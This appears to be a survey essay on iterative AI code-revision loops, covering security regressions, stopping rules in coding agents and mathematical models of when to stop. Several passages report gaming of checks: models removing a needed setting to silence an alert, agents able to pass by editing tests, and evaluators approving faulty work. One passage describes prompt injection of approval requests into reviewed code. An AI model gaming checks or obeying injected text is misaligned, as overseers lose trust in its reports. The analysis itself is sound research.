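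Earlier studies of revision loops reported only the best result so far in each run. Agyekum and Santos looked at the result after every round and found security regressions in 13.8% of timelines by an inclusive count and 3.3% by a strict one. A revision caused a regression in 24.8% of the pairs by the inclusive count and 5.2% by the strict one.

The rates per timeline are lower partly because many timelines had no pair of versions to compare. There are 1,528 more timelines than pairs, so at least 1,528 timelines had no revision in which the study could have detected a regression (calculated). Some passed on the first attempt, and others never produced code that Checkov could examine. The rates per revision are more useful for deciding whether to run another round.

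### Two buckets and two ways of counting

The counts differ because one check can apply to several parts of a system. Agyekum and Santos give the example of two *buckets*, which are containers for stored files. Both pass the encryption check, but after the model restructures the code, one fails.

The inclusive count includes a regression if a check passed anywhere before the revision and fails anywhere after it. The strict count includes one only if the check passed everywhere before and fails everywhere after. The example is a regression under the inclusive count but not the strict one, because the check still passes for the other bucket. The first row of the table shows this example, and the other rows apply the published definitions to more cases.

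| Encrypted before | Encrypted after | Inclusive count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A only | Regression | No regression |
| A and B | Neither | Regression | Regression |
| A only | A only | Regression | No regression |
| A only | Neither | Regression | No regression |

In the third row, nothing changed, but the inclusive count still includes a regression because the check passed for A before the revision and fails for B after it. In the fourth row, bucket A lost its encryption, but the strict count leaves out the loss because B had already failed the check.

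About 76% of the timelines with a regression by the inclusive count had none by the strict one. Agyekum and Santos conclude that most apparent regressions are measurement artefacts. Their data don't fully support this, since their own example is a real loss of encryption. Nobody has counted how many of the disputed cases resemble the first and fourth rows and how many resemble the third. The true rate for these checks should lie between 3.3% and 13.8%. Both counts also leave out cases where a check disappears because the model deleted the part it applied to.

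The choice of count changes other results too. In runs where the prompt included passages from security guidelines, the inclusive rate was 1.9% to 4.7% for Gemini and 32.6% to 41.2% for Mistral, depending on how random the output was. The strict count was zero for both models. All 194 timelines with a strict regression came from runs without the passages, where they made up 5.2% of timelines (calculated). The passages may have helped, but the runs that included them also used a different prompt. The logs for the other runs didn't record which model wrote the code, so a fair comparison isn't possible.

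### What caused the regressions

An automatic classifier compared the code before and after each revision that caused a regression. By the inclusive count, it classified 79.0% of these revisions as restructuring, in which the model added, removed or renamed whole parts of the system and lost some security settings in the process. It classified 15.5% as small edits that happened to change a check's result, and 3.6% as deletions of a security setting. It couldn't classify the remaining 1.9%.

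The classifier assigned one cause to each revision and tested for restructuring first. A revision that both restructured the code and deleted a security setting counted as restructuring, so deletions may well be more common than 3.6%. Agyekum and Santos didn't compare the classifier's labels with human ones.

Revisions that introduced a regression changed an average of 140 lines, compared with 54 for the others. But in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the amount of change correlated only weakly with degradation. Large rewrites were probably more dangerous in the infrastructure code because security settings there are closely tied to the parts they protect. When a model replaces one of these parts, it has to rewrite the settings too. The feedback listed the failed checks but not the passed checks that the model needed to preserve.

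Later rounds corrected 36.6% of the 2,639 individual regressions in the inclusive count, meaning that the check passed again later in the same timeline. Four in five of these corrections came in the next round. Not all corrections lasted, and in 28.5% of timelines at least one check switched back and forth. The checks that switched most often concerned access permissions, where repairing one part of the policy can break another.

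### The case for stopping after three rounds

Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third repair. They base this mainly on the average share of checks passed:

| Repairs | Timelines with results | Checks passed | Timelines with a regression so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,649 | 73.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% | 18.8% |
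| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% | 23.3% |

The fourth repair gained 0.3 percentage points, less than the 0.5 that Agyekum and Santos had chosen as the smallest worthwhile gain. The fifth lost 0.8 points.

But each row covers a different group of timelines, because a timeline ended when its code passed every check. The effect is visible in the last column, which gives the share of timelines that have had a regression at any point so far. Within a fixed group that share could never fall, yet it drops from 20.8% to 18.8% after the fourth repair. The remaining timelines were also the ones the loop hadn't managed to finish, so low averages in the last rows are less surprising. The table doesn't show what a fourth round would have done for the timelines that had already stopped, and the recommendation hasn't been tested as a stopping rule.

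Each configuration also ran only once, and results can vary between runs. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) tested 560 combinations of a vulnerability and a set-up three times each, and 22.0% gave a secure result in one run and an insecure result in another. Agyekum and Santos accept that the strict 3.3% is an order-of-magnitude estimate rather than a precise rate.

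### Why the three rates can't be compared

The 37.6% from Shukla, Joshi and Syed is an increase in the number of critical vulnerabilities. The 43.7% from Chen and colleagues is the share of programs that ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. The 13.8% from Agyekum and Santos is the share of timelines in which at least one check failed after passing, even if a later round fixed the failure. None of these figures measures the damage rate, the probability that a single revision turns a correct artefact into a faulty one.

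Suppose ten programs start with two vulnerabilities each. If revision adds eight vulnerabilities to one program and leaves the others alone, the total number of vulnerabilities rises by 40%, but only 10% of the programs get worse. If every program instead loses a safeguard in the first round and regains it in the second, the final total is unchanged and no program ends up worse, but every program had a regression in the first round.

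The experiments also differed in how secure the code was at the start. Shukla, Joshi and Syed began with secure programs, so nearly any change in security had to be a decline. The infrastructure code initially passed 73.2% of its checks, and the loop was meant to raise that figure, which it did. Agyekum and Santos describe their 13.8% as lower than the 37.6% for general code, although they acknowledge the measures differ. The comparison is not evidence that infrastructure code is safer to revise.

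### Results from newer models

None of the three experiments seems to have been repeated directly with models released in 2026. The closest study, published by Lunghi and colleagues in November 2026, tested revision loops on DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and two older Qwen models. One loop, Self-Refine, used no outside tools. In another, FDSP, the model turned Bandit's alerts into possible fixes and revised the program until Bandit raised no more alerts. Both loops were limited to five rounds. In a third method, Steering, the model received Semgrep's alerts while it was still writing and rewrote only the code from the flagged line onwards.

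The table gives DeepSeek's results on two benchmarks. RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because static analysis tends to flag their solutions, and a GPT-5.1 judge assessed the programs. The BaxBench results cover 84 of its Python tasks.

| Method | RiskyPy, working | RiskyPy, working and secure | BaxBench, working | BaxBench, working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 96.3% | 52.5% | 65.9% | 38.9% |
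| Self-Refine | 89.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 37.7% |
| FDSP | 77.6% | 66.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Steering | 82.2% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 28.6% |

On RiskyPy, every method made the programs more secure but broke some of them, and the overall gain was clear. Self-Refine did nearly as well as the methods with static analysis, so a large part of the gain didn't depend on static analysis. On the third benchmark, SecEvalPlus, revision made almost no difference. None of the methods significantly improved the combined score of either Qwen model on any benchmark.

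The collapse on BaxBench came from a single alert. The task required each application to accept connections from outside its container, a setting that static analysis flags as a risk. With Steering, the models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to put the task first. FDSP made the same change, so the attacks couldn't reach the applications and the share of successful attacks fell from 32.1% to zero.

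Lunghi and colleagues also show how much a loop can appear to gain by satisfying the tool that guides it. The methods based on static analysis significantly increased the share of good programs in all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy when programs were judged by the absence of alerts, but the independent judge confirmed a significant gain in only two. This is a reason for caution about large reductions in reported vulnerabilities, such as those in *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (Sriram, Pandita and colleagues, 2026). Its repair loop gave two small, older models feedback from a compiler, CodeQL and a tool that explores a program's possible paths. The loop reduced vulnerabilities by 96% with one model and lowered the rate of critical defects from 58.6% to 22.2% with the other. Even if these reductions partly reflect what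 the tools can detect, revision with specific feedback evidently need not make code less secure.

A specific checklist also helped current coding assistants write more secure code. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five assistants, running on models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, build a small website with a login system. The code was most secure when the assistant compared its finished code with a list of official US guidelines, reported which ones it had met, and revised the code to meet the rest. This gave better security than including the same list in the first prompt. However, the study tested only one kind of program, and its scoring was based on the same guidelines. It also tested only one round of revision, so it doesn't show whether ten rounds would make the code less secure.

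If a round introduces a vulnerability, later rounds may copy it. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) compared agents working with secure and insecure versions of the same surrounding code. Secure surrounding code led the agents to write more secure code than insecure surrounding code did, with an average gap of 7.8% for web applications and 35.4% for larger C and C++ projects. The agents could identify the vulnerability in at least 64.2% of cases but still wrote the same pattern, often citing the existing code's style as a reason. A general reminder about security raised the share of secure code but did not eliminate the gap.

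## What rules end the loop in published systems?

Most published systems combine a rule for approving the code or plan with a budget. The rules differ mainly in who or what approves the work, and each tends to fail differently.

### Passing tests

The simplest rule ends the loop when the tests pass. ReVeal and Reflexion both used this rule with tests the model wrote. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers can apply the rule with a *Stop hook*, a check that runs each time the agent finishes a turn. According to Anthropic, the hook can run a script that determines whether the agent may stop.

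A loop usually fails by accepting incorrect work, as when Reflexion stopped too soon on MBPP problems. An agent that can edit files could also pass by changing the tests. For long tasks, Anthropic suggests constraints such as "no other test file is modified".

### One critic's approval

Claude Code's `/goal` command uses a model as the verifier. The user types a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing, and Claude starts work. After each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation so far, judges whether the condition is met, not yet met, or impossible, and gives a short reason. If the condition is not yet met, Claude continues with the reason as guidance. Otherwise, the loop ends.

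The verifier, a small model, can't run commands or open files, so it may approve the work on incomplete evidence. For example, if Claude runs half the tests and reports success, the verifier can't run the rest. Anthropic therefore advises users to write stopping conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate, such as the result of a test command.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a more thorough verifier for the company's hosted agents. A separate grader compares the artefact with a written list of criteria and explains which ones it fails. The grader works in its own context, so the agent's reasons for its choices don't influence it. A vague criterion such as "The data looks good" leads to erratic grades, while a requirement for a price column with numeric values is easy to check.

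### Approval by every reviewer

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product for which Codex wrote all the code. Over five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven directed Codex as it produced about 1,500 pull requests and a million lines of code. Codex reviews each change itself, asks other agents to review it, and revises it until every agent reviewer is satisfied. People may review a change but don't have to.

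Requiring several reviewers to approve a change makes false acceptance rarer and false rejection more common. In a hypothetical example, each of three reviewers accepts 20% of faulty changes and rejects 10% of correct ones. If their errors are independent, requiring all three approvals lets through 0.8% of faulty changes and blocks 27.1% of correct ones. If they all miss the same faults, 20% of faulty changes still get through.

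Lopopolo doesn't report error rates for the reviewers, but does describe the code getting gradually worse. Codex copied existing patterns, including poor ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. A reviewer that looks at one change at a time can easily approve each step of this decline. The team later wrote its standards into automatic rules and had agents regularly search the code for violations.

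The project has few checks that can block a change, because its agents produce far more code than people have time to inspect. Lopopolo thinks this policy makes sense there because corrections are easy to make and waiting holds up a lot of work, but that it would be irresponsible in a project that produces code slowly.

### A score above a threshold

OpenHands, which makes open-source coding agents, has a critic that estimates the probability of success. According to OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*, the agent gets another round if the score is below 60%, or if the critic puts the probability of a specific problem, such as insufficient testing, above 75%. Users have to turn the feature on, and the default limit is three refinements. A low score can also end a run before the code reaches the separate review and testing agents that OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes.

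The developers trained the critic on real work sessions, few of which have a clear outcome. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that in about 6% of cases they knew whether the pull request was merged, and in about 4% they knew whether the code survived. They therefore also trained the critic to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the request, which they could label from the session record alone.

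OpenHands measured its critic's accuracy by AUC, the probability that the critic scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The best version reached 0.69 on real outcomes, so it would rank the failure higher in about three in ten pairs. A critic trained only on benchmark data scored 0.45 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

The score was more useful for choosing among fresh attempts. *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* and *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) report a test on SWE-bench Verified that accepted the first attempt whose score cleared a threshold. This rule did 17.7 percentage points better than a random choice and needed 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight. The test included only problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the gain on the whole benchmark would be smaller.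 The test also doesn't show that the score can be used to decide when to stop revising.

A score threshold can let through work that fails an explicit requirement. In one example program from OpenHands, the task description requires all tests to pass before the work is complete, but the critic's score alone decides whether the agent gets another round. In another OpenHands example, one agent translates COBOL programs into Java and a second agent scores each file out of 100, with up to 25 points each for correctness, code quality, completeness and best practices. The loop ends when the average score reaches 90, or after five rounds. A file with only 15 points for correctness would still score 90 if it got full marks for everything else (calculated).

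### Pass marks on several criteria

A separate pass mark for each criterion keeps good style from making up for broken code. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic used this rule in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), which describes three agents that build complete web applications. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator builds one feature at a time, and an evaluator acts as both critic and verifier.

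The generator and evaluator agree on the criteria for a finished feature before the generator writes any code for it. They set 27 criteria for one part of a program for making video games. The evaluator then uses Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also tests the server and the database. It then grades the product's depth, function, visual design and code. If any grade is below the pass mark, the generator gets a detailed report and must revise the work.

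The reports were specific enough for the generator to act on directly. One described a rectangle-fill tool that placed tiles only where the user started and stopped dragging. Another traced a server error to the program trying to read the word "reorder" in an address as a number.

Rajasekaran separated the evaluator from the generator because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre. But in early runs, the separate evaluator found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the work. It also tested too superficially to find subtle bugs. Rajasekaran read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its prompt over several rounds to make it more sceptical. Making the evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

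The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.5 and a request for a program to make retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9. In its version, characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls. The three agents took six hours and cost $200, and their game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

This is weak evidence that the evaluator in particular helped, because Rajasekaran ran each setup only once and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features. For the price of the longer run, Rajasekaran could have run the single agent 22 times, and one of those runs might have worked.

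The newer Claude Opus 4.6 could build for hours without the work being divided into stages, so Rajasekaran removed the stages and moved the evaluation to the end of each build. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks the model could reliably handle alone, but it still helped with harder ones. The table shows a run in which the agents built a music production program.

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
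| Planning | 4.7 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 min | $3.24 |
| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 min | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

The three evaluations made up 8% of the cost, compared with 34% for the two revisions (both calculated). In the first evaluation, the critic found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the second, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Rajasekaran doesn't give the third verdict, so it isn't clear whether this run ended with approval.

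A passing score shows only that the work met the criteria in the tests the evaluator ran. Even after the tuning, bugs remained in parts of the game maker that the evaluator hadn't explored thoroughly. Claude also can't hear, so it couldn't judge how the music sounded.

### A limit on rounds or tokens

OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex in April 2026. With this command, Codex keeps working until it judges the goal complete or has used up its token budget (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the loop also ends if the user stops it or if Codex can't continue without the user's help.

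A limit guarantees that the loop ends, whatever the quality of the work at that point. OpenAI therefore distinguishes reaching the budget from completing the goal. When Codex reaches the budget, it should stop work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and identify the next useful step.

In Claude Code, the user can write a limit into the condition, such as stopping after 20 turns. The verifier applies the limit by reading the conversation, which is less reliable than having a program count the turns. Codex doesn't automatically start another turn after one in which it used no tools, and Claude Code returns control to the user after several such turns in a row.

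The table shows what three systems leave the user when the budget ends without approval.

| System | Approval | Limit | Result at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex goal | Codex finds enough evidence that the goal is met | Token budget | Unfinished work, with a summary, obstacles and next step |
| Anthropic's hosted agents | Grader finds all criteria met | 3 iterations by default, 20 at most | Latest files and a status showing that the limit was reached |
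| OpenHands' COBOL example | Average score of at least 90 | 5 rounds | Latest files, score and critique |

None of the three descriptions mentions keep-best. In the COBOL example, every round writes to the same folder and replaces the previous score. If the fourth version scored 88 and the fifth 75, the user would get the fifth, whereas keep-best would return the fourth. In an earlier experiment on web design, Rajasekaran found that a middle version was often better than the last.

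### Little change between versions

A loop can also stop when revision barely changes the artefact. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each. They measured each change by *edit distance*, the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the next. They then divided the edit distance $d_t$ between version $t$ and the next version by the length $\ell$ of whichever was longer:

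$$\Delta_t=\frac{d_t}{\max(\ell_t,\,\ell_{t+1})}$$

They counted a text as stable when two revisions in a row each had $\Delta_t$ below 0.02 and changed the number of words by less than 3%. All 50 abstracts reached this point. At the model's default level of randomness, the average change closely followed the curve

$$\Delta_t\approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t}+0.0070$$

where $t=0$ is the first revision. This gives a change of about 6.6% in the first revision, 3.0% in the second and 1.6% in the third (calculated). The constant at the end represents small rewording that continues indefinitely. With randomness set to zero, every abstract came back unchanged at least once, yet four of the 50 still changed in the tenth revision (calculated).

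Wu, Xu and colleagues also had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the original, first revision and final version of ten abstracts, and it rated the final version best every time. They had prompted GPT-5.5 to preserve the meaning and leave good sentences alone, which probably helped the texts stop changing.

This rule can end the loop on a faulty program, because a generator that fails to detect a fault may return the same text every time. A small but very harmful edit can also satisfy the rule. In a hypothetical case, deleting a 60-character permission check from a 5,000-character program changes only 1.2% of the text, well below the threshold. Wu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture correctness and that the results may not carry over to code.

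A generator can still produce something better after its output has settled. In one of Rajasekaran's design runs, the ninth version of a museum website was polished but predictable. In the tenth, the generator replaced that design with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through.

### The generator's own decision

With Codex's goal command, the generator also decides when it has finished. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the standard for completion. OpenAI tells Codex to check this standard against files, test results or other evidence, and not to stop just because it believes the work is probably done.

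Without such evidence, models often stop while the work is still wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in mathematics, law, the humanities and other subjects. After each answer, the model could stop or revise it, for up to five turns. Each problem had a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them.

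On average, most models stopped around the third or fourth turn. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved from 29.5% to 31.3%, so more than two-thirds of its final answers still failed. More turns alone would probably not have helped much, since models that continued longer tended to score lower.

On RefineBench, the models mainly lacked information about what to fix. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini the full checklist, it reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. When they gave Claude Opus 4.1 the items its last answer had failed, its score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. That feedback came from the same checklist used for scoring, so it resembled an answer key. RefineBench isn't a coding benchmark, and an agent that can run good tests has some of the information these models lacked.

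### Handing over to a person

A loop can also end by passing the decision to a person. In Lopopolo's project, Codex handles review comments and failed builds itself and asks for help only when a decision requires human judgement. This rule fails if the agent doesn't recognise that it needs help, for example when it wrongly classifies its work as finished.

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that in most software projects, agents should review every change, and people should step in only when an agent is uncertain or the change is risky enough. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on code review, and a change often waits more than a day for comments. Monperrus also cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that human reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic.

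Coding agents make these problems worse. They produce more code than people can read, and it usually looks plausible, so reviewers tend to approve it without much scrutiny. Monperrus concludes that human approval of such code gives a false sense of safety. Review also helps teams keep a consistent style and learn about each other's work, but Monperrus thinks agents can enforce the style and explain each change.

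Monperrus makes a stronger case against human review than for agent review. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of the evidence concerns agents that fix faults in benchmark projects. Fixing a reported fault is a different skill from noticing one in a plausible change, and most of the models that Cuadron and Gupta tested missed most such faults. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, but in Song's experiment, separate reviews by the same model found partly different errors.

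One objection is that agents may not understand a system's overall design well enough to protect it. Monperrus replies that design documents and dedicated architecture reviews should protect it, since reviewers of single changes mostly comment on surface faults anyway. Lopopolo's team enforced its architecture with automatic checks but still held Friday cleanups, which shows that a series of approved changes can leave the code in poor condition.

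Another objection is that an agent can't take responsibility for harm, such as a change that violates users' privacy. Monperrus would address ethical questions when setting requirements and after release, and let people decide the cases that agents flag. This can miss a harmful change that no agent flags. The proposal is more moderate than the paper's title, though, because people would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which the law requires a named person to be responsible.

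### How approval can be false

If the same model, or a closely related one, writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the faults the generator tends to make. Monperrus acknowledges this risk and recommends requiring agreement among reviewers built on different models, using specialised models for security, and training reviewers to report uncertainty. More reviewers help only to the extent that they miss different faults. Claude and GPT-5.4 together still missed many of the planted errors in Song's experiment.

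An attacker could also hide a request to approve the change in the code under review, because a model reads comments, names and quoted text in the same input as its own instructions. This is a form of *prompt injection*, and Monperrus notes that no complete defence exists. Adding reviewers only partly helps because they all read the same text. A request in a comment doesn't affect test results, which is one reason to require passing tests as well as a model's approval.

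A generator can also pass a check without doing the task, even when no attacker is involved. The record button in Rajasekaran's music program would have passed a test that checked only whether it switched on and off. In the experiment by Lunghi and colleagues, models silenced a security alert by removing a setting that the application needed to accept connections. OpenAI advises users to state in a Codex goal what must stay intact as well as what should improve. Its example goal is to bring response times below 120 milliseconds with all correctness tests still passing, since a program can easily become faster by skipping some of its work.

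## How can one tell whether another round will help or harm?

While a loop is running, one can't observe whether the current artefact is correct or how the next revision would affect it, so a stopping rule has to rely on estimates. Two mathematical models from the summer of 2026 show how such a rule can work.

*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) assumes that the loop can score every version reliably and keep the best one. Another round then can't make the result worse, so it only has to improve the result enough to justify the resources it uses. Wu and colleagues assume that the verifier makes mistakes and that a revision can break correct work. Another round can then do harm, as when the loop rejects a valid plan, damages it and approves the result.

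### When the score is reliable

Hammar and colleagues give each version a score $x$ between 0 and 1. A final score of $x$ is worth $\beta x$, where the *payoff weight* $\beta$ is the value of a perfect score in dollars. Each round costs $c$ dollars. A loop that stops after $\tau$ rounds has a net value of $\beta x_\tau - c\tau$, and the best stopping rule maximizes the expected net value.

Let $V_k(x)$ be the highest net value the loop can expect from round $k$ onwards when its best score so far is $x$, and let $x'$ be the best score after one more round. Then

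$$V_k(x)=\max\bigl\{\beta x,\; -c+\mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}(x')]\bigr\}$$

The first term is the value of stopping now. The second is the value of paying for another round and then deciding again. The loop has to stop at the round limit, so the last value is $\beta x$, and working backwards from it gives the earlier values.

The loop should stop when the score reaches a threshold set for that round. This rule follows from two properties of the data: a higher score now never lowers the expected score after the next round, and the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. If another round isn't worth running at a score of 0.8, it isn't worth running at 0.9 either.

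The threshold might still depend on the number of rounds left, since an unprofitable round could be worth buying if it led to a profitable one. Keep-best rules this out. The best score can't fall, so after an unprofitable round the loop has the same score or a higher one, and the next round is no more profitable than the last. It is therefore enough to look one round ahead, and a single threshold works throughout. The loop should continue only while

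$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}[x'-x]>c$$

For example, if a round costs $0.01 and a perfect score is worth $1, the loop should continue only while the expected rise in score is more than 0.01. If a perfect score is worth $0.10, the expected rise has to be more than 0.1.

Hammar and colleagues tested the rule on EffiBench, a benchmark for efficient code. Programs that failed their tests scored 0, and the others scored higher the less time and memory they used. Three models, Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1, each revised solutions to 50 problems for ten rounds. A round cost an average of $0.01, $0.0025 and $0.005 respectively. The researchers used these runs to fit a curve that predicts the next version's score from the best score so far. They then searched for the threshold with the highest simulated value, which took seconds.

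On 50 new problems, the threshold had a higher average net value than any fixed limit of one to six rounds, and higher than an adaptive rule that chose among eleven thresholds using optimistic estimates of their value. This held for all three models and all four payoff weights tested. The best fixed limit changed with the payoff weight, so no single number of rounds suited every user.

Some of these wins were easy because the shortest fixed limit was one round. At a payoff weight of 0.01, a round with Haiku costs as much as a perfect score is worth, so the best policy is to keep the first draft (calculated). The adaptive rule was probably also at a disadvantage because it had to learn during the test, while the threshold came from 50 earlier problems.

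A bigger weakness is that the forecast depends only on the best score so far. A program that has failed its tests nine times gets the same forecast as one that has failed once, although repeated failure usually means the problem is hard. The rule can therefore use the whole budget on a hopeless case. A nearly finished program also gets the same forecast as a hopeless one, because both score 0.

The experiment also used the same score to stop the loop and to grade the result. A faulty program that passed the tests counted as a success for both purposes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the score is wrong.

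### When the verifier and the revision can both fail

Wu and colleagues' model has four rates. The verifier accepts a faulty artefact with probability $f$ and rejects a correct one with probability $r$. A revision repairs a faulty artefact with probability $a$ (the repair rate) and breaks a correct one with probability $d$ (the damage rate). The *belief* $b$ is the probability that the current artefact is correct, given the verdicts so far.

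Suppose the loop revises once more. The artefact is faulty with probability $1-b$, and in that case the revision repairs it with probability $a$. It is correct with probability $b$, and then the revision breaks it with probability $d$. The expected change in the probability of having a correct artefact is

$$G=(1-b)a-bd$$

Another round helps on average if $G$ is positive. Setting $G$ to zero gives $a=b(a+d)$, so the boundary is

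$$b^{*}=\frac{a}{a+d}$$

The loop should revise while the estimated probability that the artefact is correct is below the boundary, and stop once it is above. The verifier's error rates affect how accurately the loop determines which side of the boundary an artefact is on, but they don't move the boundary.

Wu and colleagues measured the rates for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on school mathematics problems. In the "favourable" setting, the model revised under normal conditions. In the "stress" setting, the researchers made the revisions harmful on purpose. The last column is calculated from the formula.

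| Setting | Repair rate | Damage rate | Boundary | Expected gain at a belief of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.423 | 0.020 | 0.954 | +0.113 |
| Stress | 0.320 | 0.786 | 0.289 | −0.454 |

At a belief of 0.70, the better choice is therefore to revise in the favourable setting and to stop in the stress setting. A rule such as "stop when you are 80% sure" would end revision too early in the favourable setting and too late in the stress setting.

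The loop's first belief $b_0$ is the share of first drafts that were correct in a labelled sample. The verifier then judges the artefact $M$ times and accepts it $S$ times, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b=\frac{b_0(1-r)^{S}r^{M-S}}{b_0(1-r)^{S}r^{M-S}+(1-b_0)f^{S}(1-f)^{M-S}}$$

With the measured rates, six acceptances out of eight give a belief of about 0.92 in the favourable setting and 0.96 in the stress setting (calculated). Although these beliefs are close, the loop should revise in the favourable setting and stop in the stress setting.

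The formula treats the eight verdicts as independent evidence. That can't be right for a test suite, which normally gives the same result every time, so eight runs provide no more information than one. Wu and colleagues note that someone then has to estimate the verifier's error rates from labelled examples.

### Good drafts are easier to harm

The same equation applies to a batch of artefacts if $b$ is the share that are correct. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, derived it independently and showed that the repair rate needed to break even rises quickly as the drafts improve. It is 3 times the damage rate when 75% of the drafts are correct, and 19 times when 95% are. At 95%, even repairing every incorrect draft cannot make up for a damage rate above about 5.3%.

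This explains why the two mixed pairs in Xiang and colleagues' experiment had opposite results. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, 72% of the drafts were correct, well below the boundary of about 93%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, 91% of the drafts were correct, above that pair's boundary of about 71%. Both boundaries were calculated from each reviewer's repair and damage rates, using the published counts.

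If a loop revises every artefact in every round and the rates $a$ and $d$ stay constant, the share of correct artefacts settles at $a/(a+d)$. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) had already derived this limit for models that correct themselves. Endless revision would therefore bring the share to the boundary, whether the drafts started above or below it.

### How approval can rise while correctness falls

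If a share $Q$ of the artefacts are correct, the average share of accepting verdicts is

$$A=f+(1-f-r)Q$$

If the verifier is better than chance and its error rates stay fixed, the acceptance rate $A$ falls whenever the share of correct answers $Q$ falls, but by less. In the stress setting, one forced revision cut $Q$ from 70% to 25%, which should lower $A$ from about 69% to 48% (calculated).

Acceptance can rise during such a fall only if the verifier's error rates also change, for instance because the new faults look more convincing than the old ones. If the false acceptance rate had risen from 0.364 to a hypothetical 0.70 in the same round, acceptance would have risen to 73%.

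Wu and colleagues trace one such failure. The task was to calculate the charge for 150 minutes, billed every 10 minutes. The first answer, $75, was correct but got only four of eight votes. The generator then revised it using a copy of the problem that had 17 minutes instead of 10, and answered $40. The verifier had the original problem but still gave the wrong answer six votes.

The stopping rule might not have prevented the revision of this answer. With the measured error rates, four votes out of eight give a belief of 0.27, just below the boundary of 0.289, so the revision would have gone ahead under the rule (calculated).

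A revision broke a correct answer at some point in 55% of the 500 stress runs, and 24% of these harmful revisions were accepted by a majority of the verifier's eight votes. If the votes were independent and had the measured false acceptance rate, a majority would accept only about 12% of faulty answers (calculated). Either the verifier made more mistakes on revised answers, or its votes tended to be wrong on the same answers.

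Other evidence suggests that model judges tend to err on the same answers. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of competition mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight model judges. A loop that treats such votes as independent will overestimate the probability that a majority verdict is correct.

### The stress test

To create the stress setting, Wu and colleagues changed numbers or conditions in the copy of the problem that the generator saw when it revised. The verifier and the final grader used the original, so a generator that correctly solved the altered problem would often turn a right answer into a wrong one. This is useful for testing whether a rule can stop a harmful loop, but the damage rate of 0.786 is weak evidence about ordinary revision.

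The table gives the share of correct final answers. The fallback is a more cautious rule, explained below.

| Setting | No revision | Five rounds | Stopping rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B, stress | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, stress | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
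| Llama 3 8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 15.0% | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| Single tool calls | 81.2% | 37.2% | 78.2% | 81.0% |

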